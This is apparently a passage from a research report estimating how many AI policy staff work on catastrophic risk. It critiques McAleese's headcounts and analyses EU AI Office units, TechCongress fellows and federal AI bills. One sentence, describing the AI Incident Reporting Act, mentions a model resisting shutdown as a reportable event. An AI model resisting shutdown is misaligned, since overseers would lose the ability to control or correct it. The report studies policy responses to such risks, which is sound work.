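The attacks became more frequent in September 2026, as industry leaders warned about advanced AI and Trump rejected an international slowdown. The Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to strong-arm the military, and Under Secretary Emil Michael called its ideology dangerous (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). The same month, the Washington Examiner article *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm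 bells* (Crozier, 2026) moved the focus of the charge from Moskovitz to Anthropic, reporting that the company's allies support organizations that warn about AI.

Some of the figures in this campaign are misleading. The Bull Moose Project, a conservative group, reported that a network centered on Coefficient Giving had spent $5.9 billion, a number the New York Post used in an article on AI "doomerism". The Pixel Envy blog post *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* calls this deceptive. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, scientific research and farm animal welfare, so its total spending is a poor measure of how much it gives to AI policy.

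Nobody appears to have measured whether the attacks reduced hiring or donations. Horizon's class of 2026 was its largest, but Horizon chose those fellows before September. Representative Moran began recruiting an AI fellow in October, and Irwin reported that other offices were expected to do the same, which suggests that at least some Republicans were not put off. An effect might show up first in Horizon's 2027 placements in federal agencies, because the agencies answer to the administration. Donations will take longer to check, since many nonprofits will not file their tax returns for 2026 until late 2027.

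## Counting staff at organizations focused on catastrophic risk

There is no reliable figure for how many people work on catastrophic risk. The most detailed count is *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a post by Stephen McAleese on two online forums where people in the field discuss their work. In September 2025, McAleese estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents did technical research on AI safety and about 500 did non-technical work, meaning policy, governance and advocacy. Only the non-technical figure is relevant to the AI policy workforce.

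### How McAleese made the count

McAleese listed organizations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports. For each one, McAleese looked at the staff page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then estimated the number of full-time-equivalent staff working on AI safety. For organizations with a broader focus, McAleese had to guess what fraction of the staff to include. CSET, for example, had more than 50 staff in 2021, and McAleese's estimate was 20. In reply to a reader, McAleese called the final number for each organization an "intuitive guess".

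The guesses add up to 489 FTEs at 45 organizations. McAleese later changed the totals in the post's text to 500 FTEs at 49 organizations, but the table still lists the original 45 organizations, so the calculations below use those.

Finally, McAleese fitted a curve to the field's history. McAleese had only each organization's current staff count and the year it started, and so assumed that each had always been its present size. This assumption gives DeepMind 10 governance staff in 2010, the year the company began, which is almost certainly wrong.

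An exponential curve fitted the data on technical staff best, with growth of 21% a year. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, so the field added roughly the same number of non-technical staff each year from 2010 to 2025. However, McAleese noticed faster growth from around 2023.

### Five growth rates from the same data

In 2022, McAleese counted about 100 non-technical staff. An increase from 100 to 489 in three years is growth of about 70% a year, but other reasonable comparisons give much lower rates.

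| Comparison | 2022 FTEs | 2025 FTEs | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded 2022 total and 2025 total | 100 | 489 | 70% |
| Unrounded 2022 total and 2025 total | 86 | 489 | 78% |
| The 12 organizations named in both counts | 76 | 166 | 30% |
| 2022 total adjusted for omitted organizations | 135 | 489 | 54% |
| The 2025 dataset's own history | 294 | 489 | 18% |

The starting figure is uncertain. The 2022 table added up to 86, with a range of 41 to 203. Annual growth was 34% if the true number was 203 and 128% if it was 41. One reader of the 2022 post thought about 55 was more accurate than the 93 it then showed, and McAleese lowered several entries in response.

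The fairest comparison uses the 12 organizations that appear in both counts, but three of them account for most of the increase. GovAI went from 10 to 40 FTEs, Epoch AI from 4 to 20, and Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence from 4 to 25. The Leverhulme figure probably rose because McAleese included more of its existing staff, as explained below.

Another 20 organizations, with 195 FTEs, started in 2023 or later, including the EU AI Office and the British and American institutes. Their posts are new, though the people in them may have done similar work elsewhere.

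The remaining 13 organizations, with 128 FTEs, already existed by the end of 2022, but McAleese's non-technical table that year didn't name them. They include the Ada Lovelace Institute, The Future Society and the AI Now Institute. The 2022 table did include 10 FTEs for "other" people, but that would cover only a few of the missing staff. As much as 30% of the apparent rise since 2022 could therefore come from adding organizations that the earlier table left out.

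The 54% in the table is an attempt to correct for this. If the 13 omitted organizations grew as fast as the 12 that both counts name, they had about 59 FTEs in 2022, which brings that year's total from 76 to 135. The 54% is probably the best of the five rates, although it still depends on McAleese's guesses for each organization.

The 18% growth figure is surely too low. It comes from assuming that every organization has always had its present staff, so an institute that doubled in size after 2022 shows no growth. For the same reason, the straight line mainly reflects when organizations started. Those that started in 2022 have 41 FTEs in total, those from 2023 have 88, and those from 2024 have 96. Those from 2025 have only 11, but the year was not over and new groups can be hard to find.

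McAleese's revised text gives another rate, about 30% a year. Linear growth has no constant percentage rate, so this is presumably an average. It matches the average growth from 10 FTEs in 2010 to 489 in 2025, but those 10 are DeepMind governance staff who did not exist. If the 2010 count were one instead of 10, the average would be 51%.

### Who is on the list

Seven organizations account for 200 of the 489 FTEs: the EU AI Office (50), GovAI (40), the UK AI Security Institute and the Leverhulme Centre (25 each), and CSET, Epoch AI and Pause AI, which campaigns for a halt to advanced AI development (20 each). All seven figures are multiples of five, which is consistent with rough guesses. An error of a few people in each would change the total by more than the combined staff of several smaller groups.

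McAleese listed 50 FTEs at the EU AI Office, 25 at the British institute and 10 at the American center. These 85 FTEs make up 17% of the total. The AI Office figure is well below the office's total staff at the time, but somewhat above the roughly 40 people who work in its AI safety unit now. The British institute's 25 are on the non-technical list, and McAleese put another 50 of its people on the technical one. The institute had about 250 staff in August 2025, so the two lists leave out most of them.

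Some of the 489 are not policy staff in the sense used here. The 15 at Open Philanthropy give out grants. Epoch AI's 20 mostly measure and forecast trends in AI, though some of that research informs policy. OpenAI and DeepMind have 10 each, and a company's governance team may spend much of its time on the company's own rules. At least 35 FTEs work for Chinese organizations, so they don't belong in a count of Western think tanks and governments, though they may well belong in a worldwide one.

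More seriously, the count omits RAND, CNAS, the Horizon Institute for Public Service and every legislature. It also omits IAPS and LawAI, which both work mainly on AI policy. Some IAPS staff may be among the five FTEs listed for Rethink Priorities, the charity that launched IAPS, but five would be too few for an institute that reported ten new hires in one year.

The gaps follow from the search method. A search for AI safety organizations finds groups that describe themselves that way, and these are often close to effective altruism. It is much more likely to miss a security think tank that studies AI and biological weapons as a national security issue, or a House committee aide who works on export controls. McAleese's list therefore covers Washington poorly, even though many of the people who influence American policy on catastrophic risk work there.

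### Readers' objections and McAleese's replies

Several readers challenged the count in the comments. One, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than people who work on AI safety. University researchers often do such work without belonging to a group with "safety" in its name. The reader accepted that some employees of safety organizations do other work, but expected the count to miss more people than it wrongly included. The reader's own center had about 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff, and McAleese had listed 10.

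McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy for the size of the field. It would leave out, for example, someone who splits the week between safety and ordinary AI research. McAleese considered adding a category for such people.

Some evidence for this objection comes from technical research. Two leading machine-learning conferences accepted 999 papers on AI safety in 2026. Of the 954 whose full text could be checked, only 150 had a confirmed link to a known safety organization, training program or funder. The list of known organizations was incomplete, and conference papers are a poor guide to policy work, which mostly appears in reports and memos. Only 26 of the 2,328 safety papers accepted at three conferences since 2019 dealt mainly with policy and governance. But if policy research has spread beyond specialist organizations in the same way, a list of those organizations will miss a growing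 share of it.

A researcher at the Leverhulme Centre, by contrast, suggested that the count was too high for the center, which also studies ethics and the humanities. The researcher thought perhaps a quarter of its 25 FTEs were relevant to the governance of the most advanced AI. That would be about six people, much closer to the four in the 2022 count. The researcher expected a similar overcount at other broad groups, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute. McAleese replied that the fractions were guesses, that some were probably too high and that the Leverhulme figure could come down.

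The same researcher asked why McAleese had included some AI companies and not others. The non-technical table includes OpenAI and DeepMind but not Anthropic or xAI. McAleese promised to add more companies.

Another reader was surprised not to find Good Ancestors, Pour Demain or the Centre for Future Generations, the Brussels think tank that criticized the AI Office's slow hiring. McAleese had not come across them and said they would be added. The revised total of 500 FTEs at 49 organizations is only 11 FTEs higher than the original, so the additions so far do little to fill the gaps in Washington.

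One commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years kept rising. The 2025 post estimates that there were more than 100 technical researchers in 2016, while the 2022 post estimated fewer than 50. If each new count finds people whom the previous one missed, the current count is probably missing people too. The commenter estimated that the technical figure was 50–100% too low. McAleese thought the revisions were partly due to the longer list, but said the new assumption about constant staff had also raised the earlier years' numbers. That assumption doesn't affect the 2025 figure, so the revisions are weaker evidence of an undercount than they seem.

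If the non-technical total also needed to be raised by 50–100%, it would be between about 730 and 980. Nobody has tested whether the same correction applies.

### Google Scholar profiles

McAleese also counted the researchers who list "AI governance" as an interest on Google Scholar. The number rose from 45 in 2022 to over 300 in 2025, about 88% a year. This measure doesn't depend on anyone's list of organizations, so it is a useful check on the direction of growth.

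Google Scholar labels are less useful for measuring the size of the workforce. Researchers choose their own labels, and a professor of law or ethics who has worked on algorithms for a decade can add "AI governance" once the term becomes popular. Many researchers who use the label study bias or privacy rather than catastrophic risk. Most congressional aides and regulators have no Scholar profile.

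In 2022 McAleese checked the 45 profiles and found only about eight people who did not work at an organization already in the count. The same check on the 300 or more current profiles would show how many researchers now work outside the listed organizations, but McAleese's 2025 post does not report one.

### Rival counts

The best-documented alternative is a January 2023 estimate for 80,000 Hours. In *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, Hilton (2023) estimated that about 400 full-time equivalents worked directly on reducing this risk worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. About three-quarters did technical research, which leaves about 100 in strategy, governance and advocacy.

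Hilton combined three estimates of FTEs in governance and strategy and got about 100. AI Watch, a database of people and organizations, gave an average of 151. An adjusted version of a count by the researcher Gavin Leech gave 100, and McAleese's 2022 table, with small changes, gave 81. Hilton's result only partly confirms McAleese's table because the table was one of its inputs.

Hilton also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, with an interval from almost none to more than 2,000. Including people such as operations staff can therefore change a count more than several years of growth. A change of method can also easily look like hiring. Hilton's total replaced an earlier 80,000 Hours figure of 300, and Hilton attributed the increase to a better estimate rather than a notable change in the number of researchers.

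The newest estimate comes from 80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (February 2026), which suggested that McAleese's combined total of 1,100 might be too low and put the number of people focused on the most important risks from advanced AI at "a few thousand". It doesn't show a calculation or separate technical from policy staff. If the total were 3,000 and the non-technical share were 45%, as in McAleese's count, about 1,350 people would be non-technical staff. 80,000 Hours encourages people to enter the field partly because so few work in it, so a high estimate doesn't help its case.

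Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, is confident that thousands of people, not tens of thousands, are working on misaligned AI. He says 80,000 Hours commissioned newer estimates from a professional forecaster, but they remain unpublished. McAleese does not appear to have published a 2026 update either.

In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made a rough count of the safety staff at AI companies and concluded that they might all fit on one transatlantic flight. Most of them do technical work and so fall outside the AI policy workforce.

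Training programs offer another check on whether the 2025 total is out of date. By spring 2026, roughly 15 to 20 fellowships in the AI safety community trained people for governance and policy work, and several hundred people a year probably completed them. If 400 did and half of them then joined one of McAleese's 45 organizations, the total would rise by 200, or about 40%, in a year, before subtracting departures. Both the 400 and the share who joined are hypothetical, and many fellows go to organizations that are not on the list or return to jobs they already had.

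These programs may explain some of the growth. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* reports that when Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) surveyed several hundred people in the field, over 60% named a specific recruitment or training project as one of the most important influences on their choice of career. Coefficient Giving funds many such projects, and people can misremember why they chose a career. The survey also covered people who had entered the field, so it can't show how many would have done so without these projects.

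### Recalculating the total

The table below applies four corrections to the 489, one at a time, using staff figures given earlier in this report.

| Correction | Change in FTEs | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Include only a quarter of the Leverhulme Centre and the Ada Lovelace Institute | −30 | 459 |
| Include only the AI safety unit of the EU AI Office, at about 40 people | −10 | 479 |
| Add LawAI (28), RAND's CAST (at least 20) and Horizon's 2025 fellows (27) | +75 | 564 |
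| Include all 160 or so non-technical staff of the UK institute | +135 | 624 |

The two reductions alone lower the total to 449, and the two additions alone raise it to 699. Applying all four gives 659, about a third more than McAleese's figure. The additions use headcounts because FTEs are not available, and some Horizon fellows may be counted twice if they work at think tanks already on the list. But the total still leaves out IAPS, CNAS and every congressional aide.

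Comparing any of these totals with the 2022 figure of 100 would not give a valid growth rate, because the 2022 count has not been corrected in the same way. That correction would require 2022 staff figures, and there are none for most of the organizations involved.

The largest correction depends on which employees should count. The British institute had about 160 non-technical employees in August 2025, and McAleese included 25 of them. The 160 probably include policy advisers as well as recruiters, lawyers, press officers and managers. Limiting the count to people who write or advise on policy, rather than including everyone the government pays to run the institute, would exclude many of them. Data on job titles could narrow down the number.

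CSET has used a more reliable method to estimate the number of people who build AI systems, but not the number of policy staff. It trained a machine-learning classifier to recognize AI development jobs in American job postings from 2010 to February 2026, then used a database of employee profiles to estimate how many people do such work. Adapting the method to policy staff would be difficult, because developers' jobs require distinctive technical skills, while a legislative assistant who spends a fifth of the week on AI has the same job title as one who never works on it. The method would probably work better for think tanks, which tend to mention AI in their job advertisements.

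## The share of AI policy work that concerns catastrophic risk

The share of AI policy work that concerns catastrophic risk can be estimated for only a few groups. The estimates run from zero to about half, depending on the group and on which subjects count as catastrophic risk. Calculating the overall share would require both the number of people who work on catastrophic risk and the total number of AI policy staff, and there appears to be no sourced figure for the total.

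### The formula and its missing terms

Divide the workforce into groups, such as the AI Office or a class of fellows. Let n be the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) in a group who work on AI policy, and f the fraction of their time that goes to catastrophic risk. Then:

share = (n₁f₁ + n₂f₂ + n₃f₃ + …) / (n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + …)

Suppose a think tank has 10 people who spend half their time on catastrophic risk, and a regulator has 30 who spend a tenth of theirs. Together they devote 5 + 3 = 8 of their 40 full-time equivalents to catastrophic risk, a share of 20%. A plain average of the two fractions would give 30%, which is too high because it weights both organizations equally even though the regulator has three times as many staff.

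The number of people working on AI policy is roughly known for a few groups. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, TechCongress has 15 fellows in its 2026 class and LawAI has a core team of 28. These are headcounts, so they may overstate the number of full-time equivalents. There is no usable figure for congressional aides, federal agencies or the large think tanks. No employer seems to publish the share of its AI policy work that concerns catastrophic risk, so it has to be estimated from job descriptions, organization charts and publications.

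The share depends heavily on the missing workforce total. McAleese's 489 FTEs would be 24% of a workforce of 2,000 and 10% of a workforce of 5,000. Both totals are hypothetical, but nothing published rules out either.

### Four ways to classify the work

The simplest way to estimate this share is by employer, treating everyone at an organization that exists to reduce catastrophic risk as working on it full-time and everyone else as not working on it at all. This is quick and works fairly well for small institutes with one purpose. It fails for RAND or CSIS, where a few people may work on catastrophic risk full-time among hundreds who don't.

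Counting staff by unit is more precise, but people in one unit can do different work, and people in different units can work on the same case. For example, the European Commission is recruiting about 40 contract staff for the AI Office's safety and compliance units from a single pool, and will place them according to their strengths and the office's needs at the time. The office's technologists and lawyers will also work in joint case teams. A count by unit would therefore exclude a lawyer in the compliance unit who spends all year on a loss-of-control case, but include a paralegal in the safety unit in full.

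A person's portfolio, the list of subjects they cover, is closer to what they do. Fellowship programs often publish portfolios, but usually in one sentence written near the start of a placement, which omits the time spent on each subject and any work that comes up later.

Published output, such as reports and bills, leaves out the memos and briefings that take up much of an aide's week, and a simple count gives a two-page bill the same weight as a long one. The ACLU (2026) and Brown University analyzed 1,804 state and federal AI bills introduced between 2023 and April 2025 and found that bills often contain language borrowed and refined from other bills. Ten similar bills may therefore represent much less than ten times the work of one.

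### The coding rule

The same definitions apply to all the samples below. The narrow share includes work whose published description concerns loss of human control, mass-casualty weapons made with AI's help, or catastrophic risk from advanced models in general. The broad share adds work on chip export controls, cybersecurity, biosecurity, reporting AI flaws and incidents, testing AI systems, terrorists' use of AI, and limits on military AI.

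A unit counts as working on catastrophic risk if its official task concerns that risk. A person who works on several subjects counts if at least one of them concerns it. A bill counts only if addressing catastrophic risk is its main purpose. The label "AI policy" or "emerging technology" alone is not enough, because either could mean almost anything.

Work on chip export controls is the hardest to classify. Of the two Horizon fellows mentioned earlier who worked on them, the one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee counts only toward the broad share. The one at the Commerce Department studied whether the controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology, according to the Washington Examiner, and so counts toward the narrow share too. Listing both fellows' work only as "export controls" would hide this difference. The broad category also includes a bill that would loosen the controls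 for Israel, because the rule classifies work by subject rather than aim.

People trained in cybersecurity also do very different jobs. Most of the AI Office's safety staff have technical backgrounds, especially in cybersecurity, according to Pisonero Hernández. They may test whether a model could attack a power grid, while someone with the same training in a congressional office might work on data breaches and robocalls.

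Biosecurity work is easy to confuse with other work on biology. For example, the AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act would make federally funded biological data easier to use in AI models. This could speed up medical research and could conceivably help someone build a model with dangerous abilities. The bill does not address that danger, so it counts toward neither share.

Work on incident reporting can be broad or narrow. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* describes a voluntary program for collecting reports of AI vulnerabilities, failures and other flaws. Many of these would be ordinary faults, so the bill counts only toward the broad share. Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would make reporting mandatory, mostly for loss of control, stolen models and weapons, so it counts toward both the broad and narrow shares.

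### The AI Office, by unit

A narrow count of the AI Office's staff working on catastrophic risk includes only the AI safety unit, which has about 40 of the office's 140 staff, or 29%. A broad count adds the compliance unit, whose staff investigate the same companies. Together, the two units had 71 people in July 2026, or 51% of the office.

Even the narrow share may be too high, because the safety unit deals with systemic risk, which is a wider concept than catastrophic risk. In its 2026 call, the Commission also asks for experts on harmful manipulation and risks to fundamental rights. If half of the unit's time went to these subjects, the office's narrow share would be 14%.

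On the other hand, the staff who fund or promote AI arguably don't research, draft or enforce policy. Counting only the two enforcement units raises the safety unit's share to about 56%.

The new contract posts could distort the figure further. If the Commission fills all 40 in 2027 and nobody leaves, the office will have 180 people. The narrow share would then be 44% if all 40 joined the safety unit and 22% if they all joined the compliance unit, even though some of the technologists might do much the same work in either unit.

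### TechCongress fellows, by portfolio

TechCongress describes each 2026 fellow's work in one sentence. None of the 15 descriptions mentions catastrophic risk, loss of control, AI-made weapons or the safety of advanced models, so the share, narrowly defined, is zero.

| What the description mentions | Fellows | Host offices |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk | 0 | |
| Chips, export controls or cybersecurity | 5 | House Foreign Affairs, China and Oversight committees; Wyden; Van Epps |
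| AI in general, or AI for national security | 5 | House Judiciary Committee; Schatz; Ocasio-Cortez; Rounds; Schmitt |
| Other subjects only | 5 | House Appropriations Committee; Warner; Matsui; Fedorchak; Trahan |

The broad share is 5 of 15, or 33%. It would be 67% if every fellow with a general AI portfolio also worked on catastrophic risk, which is unlikely. The fellow with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, for example, covers AI regulation, data centers, automation and privacy.

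Some of the 15 fellows, such as the one at the Appropriations Committee, hardly work on AI policy. Ten descriptions mention AI or semiconductors, and three of those ten (30%) also mention chips, export controls or cybersecurity. Using ten rather than 15 as the denominator therefore makes little difference to the share.

Most fellows cover several subjects. The fellow with Representative Matt Van Epps, for example, covers cybersecurity along with space, energy, trade and education. If every fellow divided their time equally among the subjects listed, the five would together spend about two full-time equivalents on chips and cybersecurity, or 13% of the class's time. Half of that comes from one fellow who works only on export controls and semiconductors.

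The descriptions probably miss some relevant work. Representative Lori Trahan's fellow is listed as covering consumer protection and privacy, but Trahan co-leads the FRONTIER Act, the most detailed federal bill on catastrophic risk. Senator Mark Warner's fellow covers AI and the future of work, and Warner has introduced a bill that would require companies to give the government access to their most advanced models at least 21 days before release. Either fellow may have helped with these bills, or other aides may have done all the work.

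The previous class was similar. None of the 14 descriptions that TechCongress published in 2025 mentions catastrophic risk, while four (29%) mention cybersecurity, chips or export controls.

### Federal bills, by main subject

Bills are a useful sample of policy output because congressional aides and committee staff do much of the work on them, often with help from fellows and think tanks. *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a list of active legislation kept by the law firm Steptoe, had 192 entries on 3 August 2026, with matching House and Senate bills counted as one entry.

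| Main subject | Entries | Share of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk (narrow) | 6 | 3% |
| Chips and technology export controls | 10 | 5% |
| Cybersecurity and theft of AI models | 7 | 4% |
| Testing and reliability of AI systems | 5 | 3% |
| Limits on military AI | 5 | 3% |
| Flaw reporting, whistleblowers and terrorists' use of AI | 3 | 2% |
| Everything else | 156 | 81% |

The broad share is 36 of 192, or 19%. Someone else applying the rule might classify a few entries differently, mostly bills on testing and on China. The narrow share is less sensitive to such judgments, since doubling it would take six more bills.

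The 156 other bills deal with sexual deepfakes, children's use of chatbots, copyright, scams, AI training for workers and medical insurance, among other subjects. None is mainly about biosecurity. The Take It Down Act is the only bill on the list that has become law. The House has passed a bill requiring yearly assessments of terrorists' use of generative AI, but neither chamber had passed any of the six bills on catastrophic risk by August.

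Steptoe's list covers selected topics, so it is neither complete nor a random sample. Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill* counted 145 AI bills introduced in the current Congress around February 2026, apparently by a different method. If Steptoe left out mostly minor bills on ordinary uses of AI, the true share concerning catastrophic risk is below 3%.

Large bills that cover many subjects can distort the count in either direction. In June 2026 Trahan and Jay Obernolte presented a draft called the Great American AI Act. It covered cybersecurity, the workforce, education, research and international cooperation as well as catastrophic risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). It would have counted as zero because it had no single main subject, while their narrower FRONTIER Act, introduced the following month, counts in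 full.

Existing categories don't separate out work on catastrophic risk. The *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* from the American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, sorts bills into five groups by intent. The group for "mitigating harms" includes bills on copyright notices, layoffs and children's chatbots, so its size wouldn't measure work on catastrophic risk. The tracker lists Representative Ted Lieu's American Leadership in AI Act under workforce and research, although the bill would also write the federal testing center into law and authorize $10 million for it.

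The same rule would work for a year of reports from large think tanks such as RAND, CSIS and CSET. The share would probably differ from Congress's, because a researcher can specialize in one danger for years while members of Congress respond to many voters and industries. The 3% and 19% therefore apply only to federal legislation.

### What the catastrophic-risk bills would do

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would make the largest developers publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and submit to outside checks, and let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would give developers seven days to tell the Commerce Department about events such as a model resisting shutdown or the theft of its weights (the numbers that determine how it works). The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large AI companies to be able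 to shut down their systems and let the Homeland Security Secretary order them to act after a serious incident.

The most drastic proposal, from Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would permanently ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set safety rules. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, proposes up to 20 years in prison for violations. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a 3 September release from Sanders's office, called the bill "forthcoming legislation", so it came too late for Steptoe's list.

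The other three bills among Steptoe's six are less well known. One would let companies share information about dangerous models, and jointly delay releasing them, without breaking antitrust law. Another, from Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test advanced systems for loss of control and use by adversaries. Warner's bill would require early access to models and create a board to decide which abilities pose a security or safety risk.

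These bills define catastrophe differently. The FRONTIER Act sets nearly the same threshold as California's law, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage from a single incident. The Kill Switch Act applies to unintended conduct by an AI system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. A trading system that lost a bank $100 million could qualify, though few people would call that a catastrophic risk.

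Demand for this work rose quickly in the summer of 2026. House members introduced four of the six bills between 25 June and 23 July, around the time OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. A share based on the whole two-year Congress therefore probably understates the share of their time that aides now spend on catastrophic risk. Four of the six bills have lead sponsors from both parties, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats.

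In November, *On exporting agency to Washington, DC* (ethanelasky, 2026), a forum post for people who work in AI, listed further Senate proposals, including a draft on advanced models. It describes most of the pending bills as more modest than pausing or slowing AI, with only the Sanders-Casar ban substantially more ambitious.

Any of these bills would create executive branch jobs if it became law. The FRONTIER Act would give a new under secretary at the Commerce Department 180 days to write rules for developers' safety plans and for licensing outside verifiers. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days to write its rules. Neither deadline looks realistic without new staff who understand advanced models, and people doing this work would clearly count toward the narrow share.

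The verifiers might have to come from outside the network that now does much of this work. The FRONTIER Act requires them to be independent of the AI industry. According to a post by ethanelasky, people involved in drafting such bills have discussed barring evaluators that take money from funders with ties to AI companies, which could exclude groups supported by Coefficient Giving. The post relies on private conversations, so the final conditions may be quite different.

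### How state bills would change the picture

State legislatures produce far more AI bills than Congress. *2025 State of State AI Policy*, a review by the tracking service MultiState.ai, counted 1,208 bills and 144 new laws in 2025, up from 634 bills and 99 laws the year before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* contrasts this record number of state laws with a federal shift toward deregulation.

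California's Senate Bill 53, one of those 144 laws, concerns catastrophic risk, but most state bills probably don't. Colorado legislators, for example, have debated who owns the image of a person's face and whether an algorithm may set someone's rent, according to CAID (2026), which tracks state AI legislation. Counting state bills would therefore probably lower the share that concerns catastrophic risk.

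The share also depends on what counts as an AI bill. In Colorado, CAID found 108 bills that relate to AI, but AI was the main subject of only 38. If three of them (a hypothetical number) concerned catastrophic risk, the share would be 3% of the larger total and 8% of the smaller one. The definition affects staff counts too, because an aide who works on a health bill with one clause about AI may or may not count as an AI policy worker.

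### A low and a high estimate

| Sample | Size | Narrow share | Broad share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office, by unit | 140 staff | 29% | 51% |
| TechCongress 2026, by portfolio | 15 fellows | 0% | 33% |
| Federal AI bills, by main subject | 192 entries | 3% | 19% |

Only the AI Office and TechCongress have both a staff count and enough detail to classify the work. Together they have 155 people. On the narrow definition, 40 people at the AI Office and none at TechCongress work on catastrophic risk, or 26% of the total. On the broad definition, 71 people at the AI Office and 5 at TechCongress do, or 49%. Both percentages are calculated as if everyone who qualifies worked on the subject full-time.

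The table below starts from the low estimate of 26% and changes one assumption at a time.

| Changed assumption | New share |
|---|---|
| Only half of the safety unit's time goes to catastrophic risk | 13% |
| The five TechCongress fellows on chips or cybersecurity count | 29% |
| The AI Office's compliance unit counts | 46% |
| The AI Office's staff outside the two enforcement units are not AI policy staff | 47% |

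The two largest changes, of about 20 percentage points each, depend on how to treat AI Office staff outside the safety unit. The fellows have little effect on the estimate because they make up less than a tenth of the 155. The estimate of 26–49% therefore mostly describes one office in Brussels, which the EU set up partly to deal with systemic risk, and it would be a mistake to apply it to AI policy staff in general.

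Including more of Washington's AI policy staff would lower the combined estimate considerably. If 300 FTEs there divided their time in the same proportions as the federal bills, with 3% on catastrophic risk in the narrow sense and 19% in the broad sense, the estimate would fall to 11–29%. The 300 is hypothetical, and the bills may not reflect how agencies and think tanks divide their time, but the calculation shows that uncounted staff affect the estimate about as much as the choice of definition does.

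Including specialist institutes would push the estimate back up. McAleese lists 40 FTEs at GovAI, and counting all their time as work on catastrophic risk would raise the low figure from 11% to 18%. That somewhat overstates the share, because GovAI also supports research on unemployment and privacy.
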